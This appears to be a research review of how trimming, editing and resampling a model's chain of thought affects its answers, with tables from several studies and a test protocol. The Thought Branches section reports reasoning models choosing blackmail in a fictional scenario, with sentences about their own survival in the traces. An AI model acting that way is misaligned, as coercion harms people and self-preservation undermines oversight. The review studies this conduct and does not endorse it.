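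*LightThinker++* (2026) describes a GSM8K problem that needed the numbers 4000, 8000 and 24000. The model reached the correct answer during its reasoning, but the second compression seems to have kept only 4000 and 24000. When the model wrote its solution, it put 4000 where that number was wrong, without leaving a visible gap. If the solution had to add the three numbers, for example, using 4000 twice would give 32000 instead of 36000.

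This is a less controlled test than deleting a line. Zhu and colleagues inferred what was missing from the model's output, and did not restore 8000 to see whether that would correct the answer. Compression had also changed the rest of the trace. They say such failures are common on GSM8K, but compression lowered one model's average accuracy there only from 90.9% to 90.1%, so the average hardly shows them.

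LightThinker++, their newer system, keeps written summaries instead and lets the model reopen earlier passages. In another GSM8K problem, the summary did not reliably preserve the fact that John has two Lego sets. The model reopened the passage, found the number and continued correctly. A version that could not reopen passages averaged 53.6% over four sets of questions, compared with 60.0% for the full system and 59.6% for a model that kept its whole trace.

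Repetition also seems to protect against this kind of loss. When Zhu and colleagues trained the original LightThinker on wordy traces with many restatements, it scored 62.8% on average, almost the same as without compression. Trained on denser traces, it scored about 52%, while an uncompressed model trained on the same traces scored about 60%. The two sets of traces differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a restatement serves as a spare copy of a number.

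### What makes some content costly to lose

In these experiments, trimming mostly harms the answer when it removes an intermediate result that appears nowhere else and that the model cannot quickly work out again. Removing pronouns, connecting phrases and announcements does little harm because they seldom contain a result.

Removing words does harm when they are the only record of what a number refers to, as in the traces that had lost both their question and the order of their lines. A word such as "half" can safely be removed if an equation repeats the relation, but may be needed if none does. A rule that keeps every digit and deletes every pronoun would often be right, but it would keep many redundant copies of the same information and sometimes delete a word that the answer needs.

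### Outside mathematics

In mathematics, results are usually digits and the explanation around them is usually letters, so the two are easy to separate. But a medical trace might state a crucial result in words, such as "the scan rules out a fracture", and in a program, letters form the commands and variable names. Chen and colleagues removed letters only on AIME, so we can't assume their finding that prose is dispensable holds for medical or programming tasks.

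They did test shuffled lines on science and programming. On GPQA, shuffling did not change two models' accuracy and lowered the third's by 2.5 points. On CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.6 points, which contradicts their statement that the loss was below half a point in every field. Line order plausibly matters more when the answer is a program, because shuffling also scrambles any draft code in the trace. Shuffling the words within each line lowered OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy on CodeElo from 56% to 4% but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 63% to 66%. Tolerance for damaged text therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

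Lyu and colleagues found that students kept their accuracy under much stronger pruning on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than in mathematics. Their explanation is that many different arguments can support the same answer to a general question, while a calculation needs exact intermediate values. The format may also help, because both tests are multiple choice and a student with a damaged argument can still pick the right option.

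For medicine and history, the smaller DeepSeek-R1-7B gives a better test than QwQ because its accuracy, unlike QwQ's, depended on having a trace. Without one, its accuracy fell from 62% to 52% on college medicine and from 62% to 48% on high school history. When Li and colleagues removed 80% of the lowest-entropy steps, it scored 62% on medicine and 64% on history.

The model kept its accuracy after losing many steps, but those steps were very short, so it still had most of the text. Removing them cut only 19% of the tokens in medicine and 7% in history. Oddly, the history figures list the traces with 90% of the steps removed as slightly longer than those with 80% removed.

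## Experiments that edit the trace and let the model continue

If a model must answer immediately after its chain of thought is edited, its answer shows what the remaining text supports. Letting it continue reasoning makes the result also depend on whether it detects what was removed or changed and can repair it.

To see how far apart the two results can be, let f be the chance of a correct answer if the damage stays in place, r the chance that the model repairs it, and g the chance of a correct answer after a repair. Then

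success after resuming = r × g + (1 − r) × f

If f is 0.1, r is 0.9 and g is 0.95, the model succeeds about 87% of the time, although a forced answer would be right only about 10% of the time. But the same success rate could also occur if the damage did little harm, so that f was high and the model had nothing to repair.

### Damage to a model's own trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition problems that all the models had solved and worked with each model's own correct traces. They cut each trace at about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, discarded everything after the cut, and then changed the text before it in one of seven ways:

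- they added a correct step written by another model
- they paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut
- they scattered random characters through the last step until it was unreadable
- they replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- they added a wrong step
- they added a false mathematical statement
- they replaced the last step with the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic.

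None of these edits only deletes text. Replacing the last step comes closest because it removes the step's contents, but the model must also process the replacement text.

Each model then continued eight times from each damaged trace. A problem is at-least-once robust if one or more of the eight answers are correct, majority-robust if at least five are, and all-robust if all eight are. If each continuation has an independent 80% chance of being right, the problem will almost always be at-least-once robust, but it will be majority-robust 94% of the time and all-robust only 17% of the time. Von Recum and colleagues mainly report majority robustness, which can look nearly perfect even when one continuation in five is wrong.

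The detailed results appear to give the percentage of individual continuations that were correct, since the printed figures are more finely graded than a count of 600 problems would allow. The table shows the earliest and latest cuts for three of the models.

| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut at 10% | Cut at 90% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, cut at 10% | Cut at 90% | QwQ-32B, cut at 10% | Cut at 90% |
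|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 85.1% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Paraphrase | 79.1% | 94.5% | 81.3% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Random characters | 80.2% | 92.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 83.1% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 84.7% | 76.5% |
| Wrong step | 81.6% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| False statement | 82.9% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
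| Unrelated opening | 82.5% | 87.4% | 91.8% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 87.7% |

Larger models generally recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. But the smallest model failed 15% of the time at the earliest cut even when the added step was correct. A wrong step lowered its success by only another 3.5 points there, and by about 3 points at every other cut. So most of the effect of timing on this model doesn't come from the wrong step. After a cut at 10%, the model has to write almost the whole solution again, which a weak model will sometimes fail to do. It may also have solved some of the 600 problems by luck the first time.

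The larger models' near-perfect results are weaker evidence of repair than they seem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved all of these problems, so a much larger one could probably solve most of them from the question alone. After an early cut, it can start again without using the damaged text. When von Recum and colleagues let one model continue another's trace, the result depended mostly on which model continued it. QwQ met the majority criterion on 97% of the traces the smallest model had begun. The smallest model met it on 67% of QwQ's traces and 65% of its own.

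Some large models also had trouble with particular edits. EXAONE-Deep-32B gave the right answer only 49% of the time after an early switch to an unrelated topic. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph near the end of QwQ's trace hurt its performance more than inserting one near the start, although it had less work left to do. The effect of timing therefore varies by model and edit.

Results were broadly similar on the other two sets of problems, 231 in science and 326 in logic. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five, while QwQ's fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

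### Repair through doubt

After an edit, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no" and returned to the problem. In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote that this wasn't right, went back to the wording of the question and produced the correct equation.

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model read the 20 sentences after each edit and mark those that suggested an error or something irrelevant in the earlier reasoning. It marked 15% of sentences in undamaged traces. The share rose sharply after noise or false statements and only slightly after a correct step from another model, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was a little higher in continuations that ended in the right answer.

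This fits the idea that doubt helps a model recover, but an able model might both express more doubt and solve more problems. A better test is to add doubt, which the researchers did on the logic problems by putting the word "Wait" straight after the edit. When the edit was an early switch to an unrelated topic, the share of problems meeting the majority criterion rose by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over the models. After a wrong step, it rose by less than one point at every cut. Most of the models already recovered from nearly all the wrong steps, so there was little room to improve. Still, the evidence is clearest that "Wait" helps bring a model back to the question, and much weaker that it helps a model find a mistake in its working.

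Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced expressions of doubt. They appeared in only 7% of the paraphrased sentences and 8% of the sentences the models wrote next, so the models seem to have continued in the more confident style. With a cut at 10%, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after a paraphrase and 99% after a correct step from another model. QwQ and EXAONE, the two largest models in the detailed mathematics results that had not been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost almost no accuracy.

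Mistakes in the paraphrases may account for part of this 18-point loss, but they could not easily explain all of it. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases with the original mathematics traces and judged 93% to be logically equivalent, and QwQ had no such loss. The paraphrases also made the later reasoning much shorter for most models, so the missing doubt, the shorter reasoning, or both could be responsible. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the majority score on the logic problems by only 3 points, which suggests that one word of doubt is not enough to restore the earlier way of reasoning.

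### The cost of recovering

A model can keep its answer after its trace is damaged but write much more to reach it. Von Recum and colleagues measured how much longer each trace became, not counting the text they had inserted. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace by 53% to 665%, with a median of 158% across the nine models. Inserting a wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% for eight of the models. The irrelevant paragraph therefore added more length than a plausible error, even though it was clearly not mathematics.

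The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about seven times as much after a Wikipedia paragraph and between four and six times as much after every other kind of edit. Even a correct step made its traces 404% longer. Resuming from a cut trace may have disturbed this model regardless of what the edit contained. Its accuracy was mostly between 89% and 95%, so accuracy alone would not have shown this.

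### Prepared solutions with mistakes in them

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. The solutions came from the data set rather than from the models. Each model completed both a damaged version and a clean one, which served as a control. The study tested five kinds of damage, with 100 problems for each.

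A wrong equation, such as 42 + 14 = 54, replaced a correct one. A change of units converted a result, for example from minutes to seconds. A false claim was added that the problem's author believed a wrong equation, but the correct one was left in place. Skipped steps removed part of the working, and extra steps added irrelevant remarks. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

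| Model | Wrong equation | Changed units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
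| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Only the smallest model lost 15 points from skipped steps, and nine of the 13 models lost nothing. With 100 problems, one point is one problem, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also estimated how model size affects the ratio of accuracy with a damaged chain of thought to accuracy with a clean one. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the ratio rose by about 0.19 for wrong equations, 0.03 for skipped steps and less than 0.01 for extra steps. These slopes are rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models.

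The skipped-steps test is close to a forced answer, because the prompt ends with "Therefore, the answer is:". Some models answered immediately. In one problem, Rachel is 4 years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34. The shortened solution stopped at 34 − 4 = 30, and Ministral 3B answered 17, although Rachel is 19. On another problem with the same kind of ending, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps before it answered. The test therefore measures both whether a model can answer without the missing steps and whether it can disregard a request to answer at once.

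The extra steps may have been harmless simply because the model often had only to copy out an answer already in the text. In the printed example, one of the added remarks gives Rachel's age as 19, which is the answer. The clean solutions in this part of the experiment also seem to have been more complete, since Ministral 3B finished 99% of them correctly, compared with 78 to 86% in the other four parts.

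The large gap between a wrong equation and a false claim is more informative. Both show the model a wrong result, but only the wrong equation removes the right one, and it did six times as much harm on average. The models may also have distrusted the false claim because it was presented as something someone else "thinks". Even so, the difference fits the earlier finding that losing the only copy of a number does the most harm.

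It may also help explain why wrong steps did so little damage in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues. They added a wrong step after the correct ones, so the earlier results were still in the trace. Their models had also learned to reason at length and were continuing their own traces, whereas many of the models in *Fragile Thoughts* were ordinary assistants completing a short solution. GPT-4o mini, for example, took the 54 in the wrong equation above, halved it and answered 27 instead of 28, without correcting the sum.

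### When one word redirects the answer

The experiments so far insert text that the researchers chose. Another approach is to go back to some point in the trace and resample from there. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for single tokens with GPT-3.5, an older model that wrote short traces. At every token in one response, they looked for alternatives that the model had given a probability of at least 5%. For each alternative, they replaced the original token, discarded the text after it, and sampled 30 new continuations.

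If w is a possible token at position t, the expected distribution of answers is

o_t = Σ p(w | earlier text) × (distribution of answers after w)

A sudden change in this distribution marks a forking token. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Before it wrote a name, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once it had written "Mia", nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara. In a GSM8K problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

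Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such change in 27% of the GSM8K responses and 30% of the AQuA responses. The share was 63% for a task that requires joining the last letters of four names, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. These percentages are approximate because they tested only about 30 responses per task. The method also takes a lot of compute, using around a million tokens for each response.

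Small risks at many tokens can add up. If h_t is the chance that the model would have picked a token at position t that greatly changed the distribution of answers, the chance of getting through the whole response without such a change is

survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

(The formula printed in the paper is slightly different, but it would make survival rise along the response, and the paper's plots show survival falling.) With a risk of 0.8% at each of 200 tokens, survival is about 20%. The average on GSM8K was 18%.

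A trimming test may miss a forking token. If the model has written "Mia" and then several sentences about Mia Sara, deleting the first "Mia" is unlikely to bring back the right answer, because the word affected the answer through those later sentences, which are still there.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the same idea to whole sentences. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else in its place.

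Let S_i be the original sentence and T_i the one that the model writes instead. A stands for the final answer when S_i stays, and A′ for the final answer when the model writes T_i. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A)]

The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

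D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

Only replacement sentences with a different meaning are counted, because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose that, with some sentence in place, the model answers 876 in 90% of continuations and 856 in the rest, and that a sentence with a different meaning makes the two answers equally likely. The importance is then 0.51. But if 80% of the new sentences repeat the old one, the unfiltered continuations still give 876 in 82% of cases, and the measured importance falls to 0.03 just because the model was so likely to write the same sentence again.

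The filter turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the data set. One weakness is that two lines that differ only in one digit may well count as the same, although in arithmetic that digit can decide the answer. Another is that the filter discards repeats, so if the model repeats itself in 95 of 100 continuations, only five are left to compare.

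Sentences that set out a plan, or that express uncertainty and backtrack, were the most important, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier tokens, also concentrated on sentences that involve planning, doubt or checking. Bogdan and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.22) between this attention and a sentence's effect on later ones, and they warn that a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives.

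These results come from 20 traces from one model, on problems where the outcome was often close to a coin toss. Von Recum and colleagues instead selected problems that every model had solved. The two findings are therefore consistent, even though one sentence could redirect the answer in the first experiment and whole paragraphs of nonsense usually failed to do so in the second.

### Content that comes back

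Resampling one sentence doesn't guarantee that its content stays out of the trace, because the model may write the same thing ten lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly. Whenever a similar sentence came back, they replaced it too. The number of replacements needed before the content stayed away is its resilience. They then measured importance using only the continuations from which the content was completely absent:

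importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

In the main test, four reasoning models had to decide whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. The researchers studied 20 traces from each model that ended in blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four replacements, and the outcome hardly changed without them. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler measure had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

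Some of the effect of the planning sentences follows almost by definition, because a model that never writes a plan for blackmail anywhere in its trace is unlikely to commit it. The continuations that pass this stricter filter may also have turned to another course of action early on, in which case the missing sentence isn't their only difference. The result for the sentences about survival is harder to explain in these ways, since a model could easily commit blackmail without writing them.

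Macar and colleagues also asked whether the source of inserted text matters. An insertion is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. The researchers got the on-policy sentences by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning.

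Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while some kinds of on-policy sentence eliminated it. Macar and colleagues suggest that text that doesn't fit its surroundings triggers error correction, so the model ignores or quickly overrides it. In the blackmail scenario, 24 to 28% of off-policy insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of on-policy ones.

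The difference may also arise because a sentence sampled on the spot can refer to the people and plans in that particular trace, while a handwritten one is usually more general. A specific objection might work better than a general one even if both sounded equally natural. The immediate effects differed less than the final decisions did. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of the on-policy sentences changed the model's plan, compared with 62 to 65% of the off-policy ones.

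If the explanation also holds for mathematics, experiments with inserted errors may make models look more robust than they are. A model can fairly easily recognise a wrong step written by another model, or a paragraph about history, as foreign. Its own mistakes follow naturally from the earlier steps and may be less likely to make it write "Wait".

### Where the two designs disagree

Bogdan and colleagues compared both designs on the same traces. When they forced an answer before and after each sentence, calculations changed the distribution of answers most. When they resampled instead, plans and changes of direction had the largest effect. A calculation supplies a value that the model can use immediately, but if the plan already makes that calculation nearly certain, the model will usually write it again. The plan can determine which calculations follow, even though it supplies no value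 itself.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is written 110, not 0110, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of ending with the right answer then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done any of the conversion.

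An answer can therefore be fragile when forced but robust when the model continues. This happens when the edit removes a value that the model needs and can recalculate in writing, such as 408 in the pencil problem. The earlier experiments that forced answers counted these cases as flips. They are failures if the goal is to save tokens by stopping the model early, but they don't show that the model can no longer solve the problem.

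An answer can also be robust when the model must give it at once but fragile when the model continues reasoning. With 90% of its trace in place, QwQ had probably done enough on these easy problems to answer correctly at once. But when it resumed after an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, it was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 1% after a correct step. More reasoning gives a model more chances to make mistakes as well as to recover from an edit. Similarly, once the conversion is complete, deleting the decision to do it in sentence 13 should not affect a forced answer, but returning to that point and choosing differently may lead the model to answer 20.

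The two tests in that last comparison remove different text. A leave-one-out test keeps everything after the deleted step, while resampling discards it, as does the method of von Recum and colleagues. None of these experiments deletes one step from the middle of a model's own trace, keeps the later steps and then lets the model continue from the end. Such an experiment would show whether forced answers flip because the model cannot recover the deleted information or only because it has to answer before it can work it out again.

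## When the flip comes from the test and not from the reasoning

When a model copies its answer from a statement in the trace, changing that statement may flip the answer, even though every calculation is still there.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this affects tests that edit the end of a trace. The traces were GSM8K's worked solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia split each solution into thirds and damaged one third at a time by swapping plus and minus signs, raising numbers by one and exchanging phrases such as "plus" and "minus". Garcia then ran the same test on solutions without the answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model.

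| Part damaged | Answer line present | Answer line removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line present, damaging the last third caused a drop of 76 percentage points, and damaging the rest caused no drop. Without the line, damaging the last third caused a drop of only 4 points, and damaging the middle third caused a slightly larger one.

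The 19-fold figure is imprecise. Garcia reports p = 0.022 on 300 problems, but this tests whether the remaining 4-point loss could be zero (18 problems got worse and 6 got better), not the ratio. The 95% interval for the remaining loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95 even if the 76-point loss were exact. Garcia describes the comparison as 300 matched problems, but in the tables the 76-point loss comes from a set of 100. The main finding still holds, because a gap between 76 and 4 points is far too large to be chance.

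The meaning of the gap is less clear. Raising numbers by one turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25", so damaging the last third also planted a wrong answer. Removing the answer line left accuracy at 96%, so deleting it barely affected this model, even though altering it severely reduced accuracy. That difference matters when applying the result to trimming. In a separate test on 200 problems, though, accuracy without the answer line was only 58%, compared with 6% for the question alone.

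The last third of a short solution may also contain little besides the answer line, so removing that line may leave hardly any mathematics there to damage. Garcia removed only sentences of the form "The answer is", so a final equation could still have shown the answer.

Two other sets of problems support the general point. On 100 competition problems, damaging the last third of the solution lowered R1-Distill-7B's accuracy from 69% to 6% when the solution ended with a boxed answer, but only from 54% to 51% when it did not. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions set out the important quantities early and never restate the answer. On these, damaging the first third lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while damaging the last third lowered it to 70%.

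Garcia presents the GSM8K test as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' method. But Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and traces the model had written itself, so the result does not show that their findings have the same flaw.

### Correct working with a wrong answer line

Garcia tested all four combinations of right or wrong working with a right or wrong answer line to separate the effects of the two. Each combination had 300 problems for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

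| Working | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The trace in the second row would look extremely robust. Its working is wrong, but the model nearly always answers correctly because the answer line is intact. In the third row, the working is right, but one wrong line makes most of the answers wrong.

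Garcia concludes that the models follow the stated answer and make little use of the working. The last two rows don't quite support this, because correct working raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger even when the answer line was wrong.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the working to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. Whether the model wrote the working itself seems to matter less. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 69% of the time after its own working and 63% of the time after the supplied solutions, a difference that could be due to chance.

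The model still needed the calculations to reach an answer in the first place. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 problems and forced an answer after each step. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. Once the answer was in the text, however, the model could read it from there.

### How model size changes the effect

In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models followed the wrong answer line much less often. On the same 100 problems, the model with 7 billion parameters followed it 59% of the time, the 14-billion model 6% and the 32-billion model 1%. The 32-billion model got 94% of the problems right despite the wrong line but only 30% from the question alone, so it must have used the working. Without an answer line, it answered every problem correctly, and damaging any third of the working then lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points.

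Model size doesn't fully explain how often a model follows the wrong line. Of two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 followed it 30% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%, although the Qwen3 test used a different version of the prompts. The effect also doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger. In what Garcia lists as the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 63% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B always did.

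Garcia tested no closed models and none above 32 billion parameters. The trend suggests that a stated answer may mislead frontier models less often. But a large model can still copy a correct answer line if the trace contains one, so the trace could look more robust than it would with the working alone.

### Altered final digits

Models trained to reason at length can also ignore correct steps and adopt a wrong result. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Process or Result?* when they gave five reasoning models traces in which they had changed the final digits of calculated results but left the steps leading to them correct.

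The scores run from 0.5, when a model fully resists the alteration, to 1, when it always adopts the altered result. A score of 0.75 is therefore the midpoint of the scale and doesn't mean that the model was misled three times out of four. The test used only six word problems, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

Suppose the trace in the pencil problem ended with a sixth line, "The answer is 876". Deleting the first five lines would probably leave the answer unchanged, so the trace would seem robust. Changing 876 to 877 in the last line might flip the answer, so that line would seem critical. But the line contains no calculation, and the model could not have written it correctly without the multiplications above it.

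### Other sources of false flips

Sampling variation produces flips even when trimming has no effect. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time from the full trace and 90% of the time from the trimmed one. If an experimenter collects one answer from each, a correct answer will become wrong in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of traces. Garcia avoided sampling by always taking the most probable token. This makes a run repeatable, but one answer per trace is not enough to tell a wide answer margin from a narrow one.

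An unnatural gap, or the text that fills it, can have a large effect. The choice of marker hardly mattered in the entropy experiment described earlier, but in Garcia's test it changed Phi-3-mini's accuracy by 49 points. The model was right 41% of the time when "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line, and 90% of the time when "The calculation above gives the result." replaced it. Both versions removed the same content, so the difference came from the filler. But the model scored only 34% with the correct answer line in place, which suggests that something else in the prompt, or in the program that read the replies, was also at fault.

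Using a different model to read the trace can also change the result. For example, Qwen3's MATH-500 traces seemed only a third as redundant when GPT-4o mini answered from them.

How a chain of thought is split into steps determines what a single deletion can remove. If "408 + 468 = 876" and "The answer is 876" are separate steps, deleting either one leaves the answer in the text, but if they belong to one paragraph that is treated as a single step, one deletion removes both copies. Chowdhury and Manocha found larger minimal cores when they split by paragraph, though this doesn't show how much the splitting rule changes the rate of flips.

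Cui, Hooi and colleagues found that the wording around a trace also affects how often models adopt an altered result. In Garcia's experiments, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a plainly worded wrong answer 59% of the time and a more forceful one 100% of the time. The two tests used different sets of problems, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. A prompt that forces the answer can have a similar effect, for example by suggesting that the model should summarise the trace instead of checking it.

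Finally, the program that marks the answers may fail to recognise a correct one. In Garcia, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign before the right number, such as −260 for 260, often enough to create a false result by itself.

| Qwen 2.5-7B, 200 problems | Answer line present | Answer line removed | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match required | 65.5% | 32% | 33.5 points |
| Sign ignored | 99% | 99% | 0 points |

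Removing the answer line seems to flip a third of the answers under exact marking, but none on balance when the sign is ignored. Which marking is right depends on the question being studied. A stray minus sign is a real error if the answer goes straight to a user, but it is poor evidence that the model lost a calculation. The same fault may explain why this model's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% when Garcia removed the answer line in the main experiment. Marking programs can also wrongly treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, or the same number with and without its unit.

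### Does editing change how the model works?

All the problems so far have fairly direct remedies. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general objection that editing a trace may change how the model uses it, so the result may not show how the model uses an unedited one.

Kang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in 256 traces with a fixed format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the trace first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed a digit in the trace and checked whether the model's next result changed to match. It did so only 39% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

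The model usually corrected the error when it could continue writing, even though these results would normally suggest that it often ignored its trace. Of 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, 73% corrected the error explicitly. Another 10% added an unnecessary step that brought the sum back to the right answer, as in "252 + 500 − 325" for 252 + 175. Only 3% carried the error through to the end.

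Kang and colleagues therefore suspected that the model detected the altered digit and drew on other text instead. They tested this by controlling the model's attention to earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from 20 unedited additions and forced the model to use those patterns while it read the edited traces. For the step that adds the tens, the results were:

| Attention during the edited run | Result follows the altered digit |
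|---|---|
| Free to change | 21% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited runs | 15% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited runs | 73% |

The middle row controls for the effect of fixing the attention at all. Its result is close to the first row's, so the rise to 73% seems to depend on using the ordinary attention patterns. Apparently the model uses the tens step when nothing is wrong with that step, and the edit made the model stop using it. Changing the digit's representation inside the network gave similar results. The change carried through to the answer most often when it was made in layers 5 to 19, perhaps because earlier changes left the model time to compensate and later ones came too late to affect the answer.

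This objection applies most directly to answers that survive an edit. A model may rely on a number until someone alters it, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the number was unused. A flip is harder to explain this way, but not impossible. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an intervention activated a pathway that the model did not normally use.

The best reply comes from their own experiment. Fixing the attention is also an intervention, and without it they could not have concluded that the model normally relies on the tens step. If no intervention could reveal anything about undisturbed behaviour, their main evidence would fail along with everyone else's. Their experiment shows instead that one kind of edit has a side effect, and that a suitable control can detect and measure it.

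There are also reasons to expect a smaller side effect from trimming. A deleted line leaves no false number for the model to detect, whereas a wrong digit contradicts the text around it. Three-digit addition is also easy enough that the model may not need a trace to find the answer, which should be less common with harder problems. Kang and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the effect persists on harder problems, because each step is still easy. They tested neither deletions nor harder tasks, so it is unclear how far the objection applies.

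Some evidence about written reasoning avoids this problem because it involves no edited traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate prompts. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This is a reason to doubt some traces, but it doesn't show which step an answer needed, so it can't replace a deletion test.

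### A protocol for trimming tests

Garcia recommends three checks: confirm that the trace raises accuracy over the question alone, record where the answer appears, and damage every part of the trace, not just one. A trimming test must also account for random variation and the amount of text removed. The following order covers both.

1. Remove stated answers. This includes boxed answers and equations that end in the final result. An experimenter who then discards traces that no longer lead to the right answer, as Nikankin and colleagues do, should report how many this removes. The stripped trace now serves as the full trace in every later comparison.

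2. Measure flips with no edit. The experimenter forces several answers from the stripped trace, using the same reader, prompt and marking program as in the edited runs. A sample of the replies marked wrong should also be read by hand, since a misplaced minus sign or an empty reply can look like a flip.

3. Measure accuracy with no trace. The trace has to raise accuracy for the test to mean anything, but even a large gain doesn't prove that the model followed the argument. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, found that even a trace with all its words shuffled gave substantially better results than no trace.

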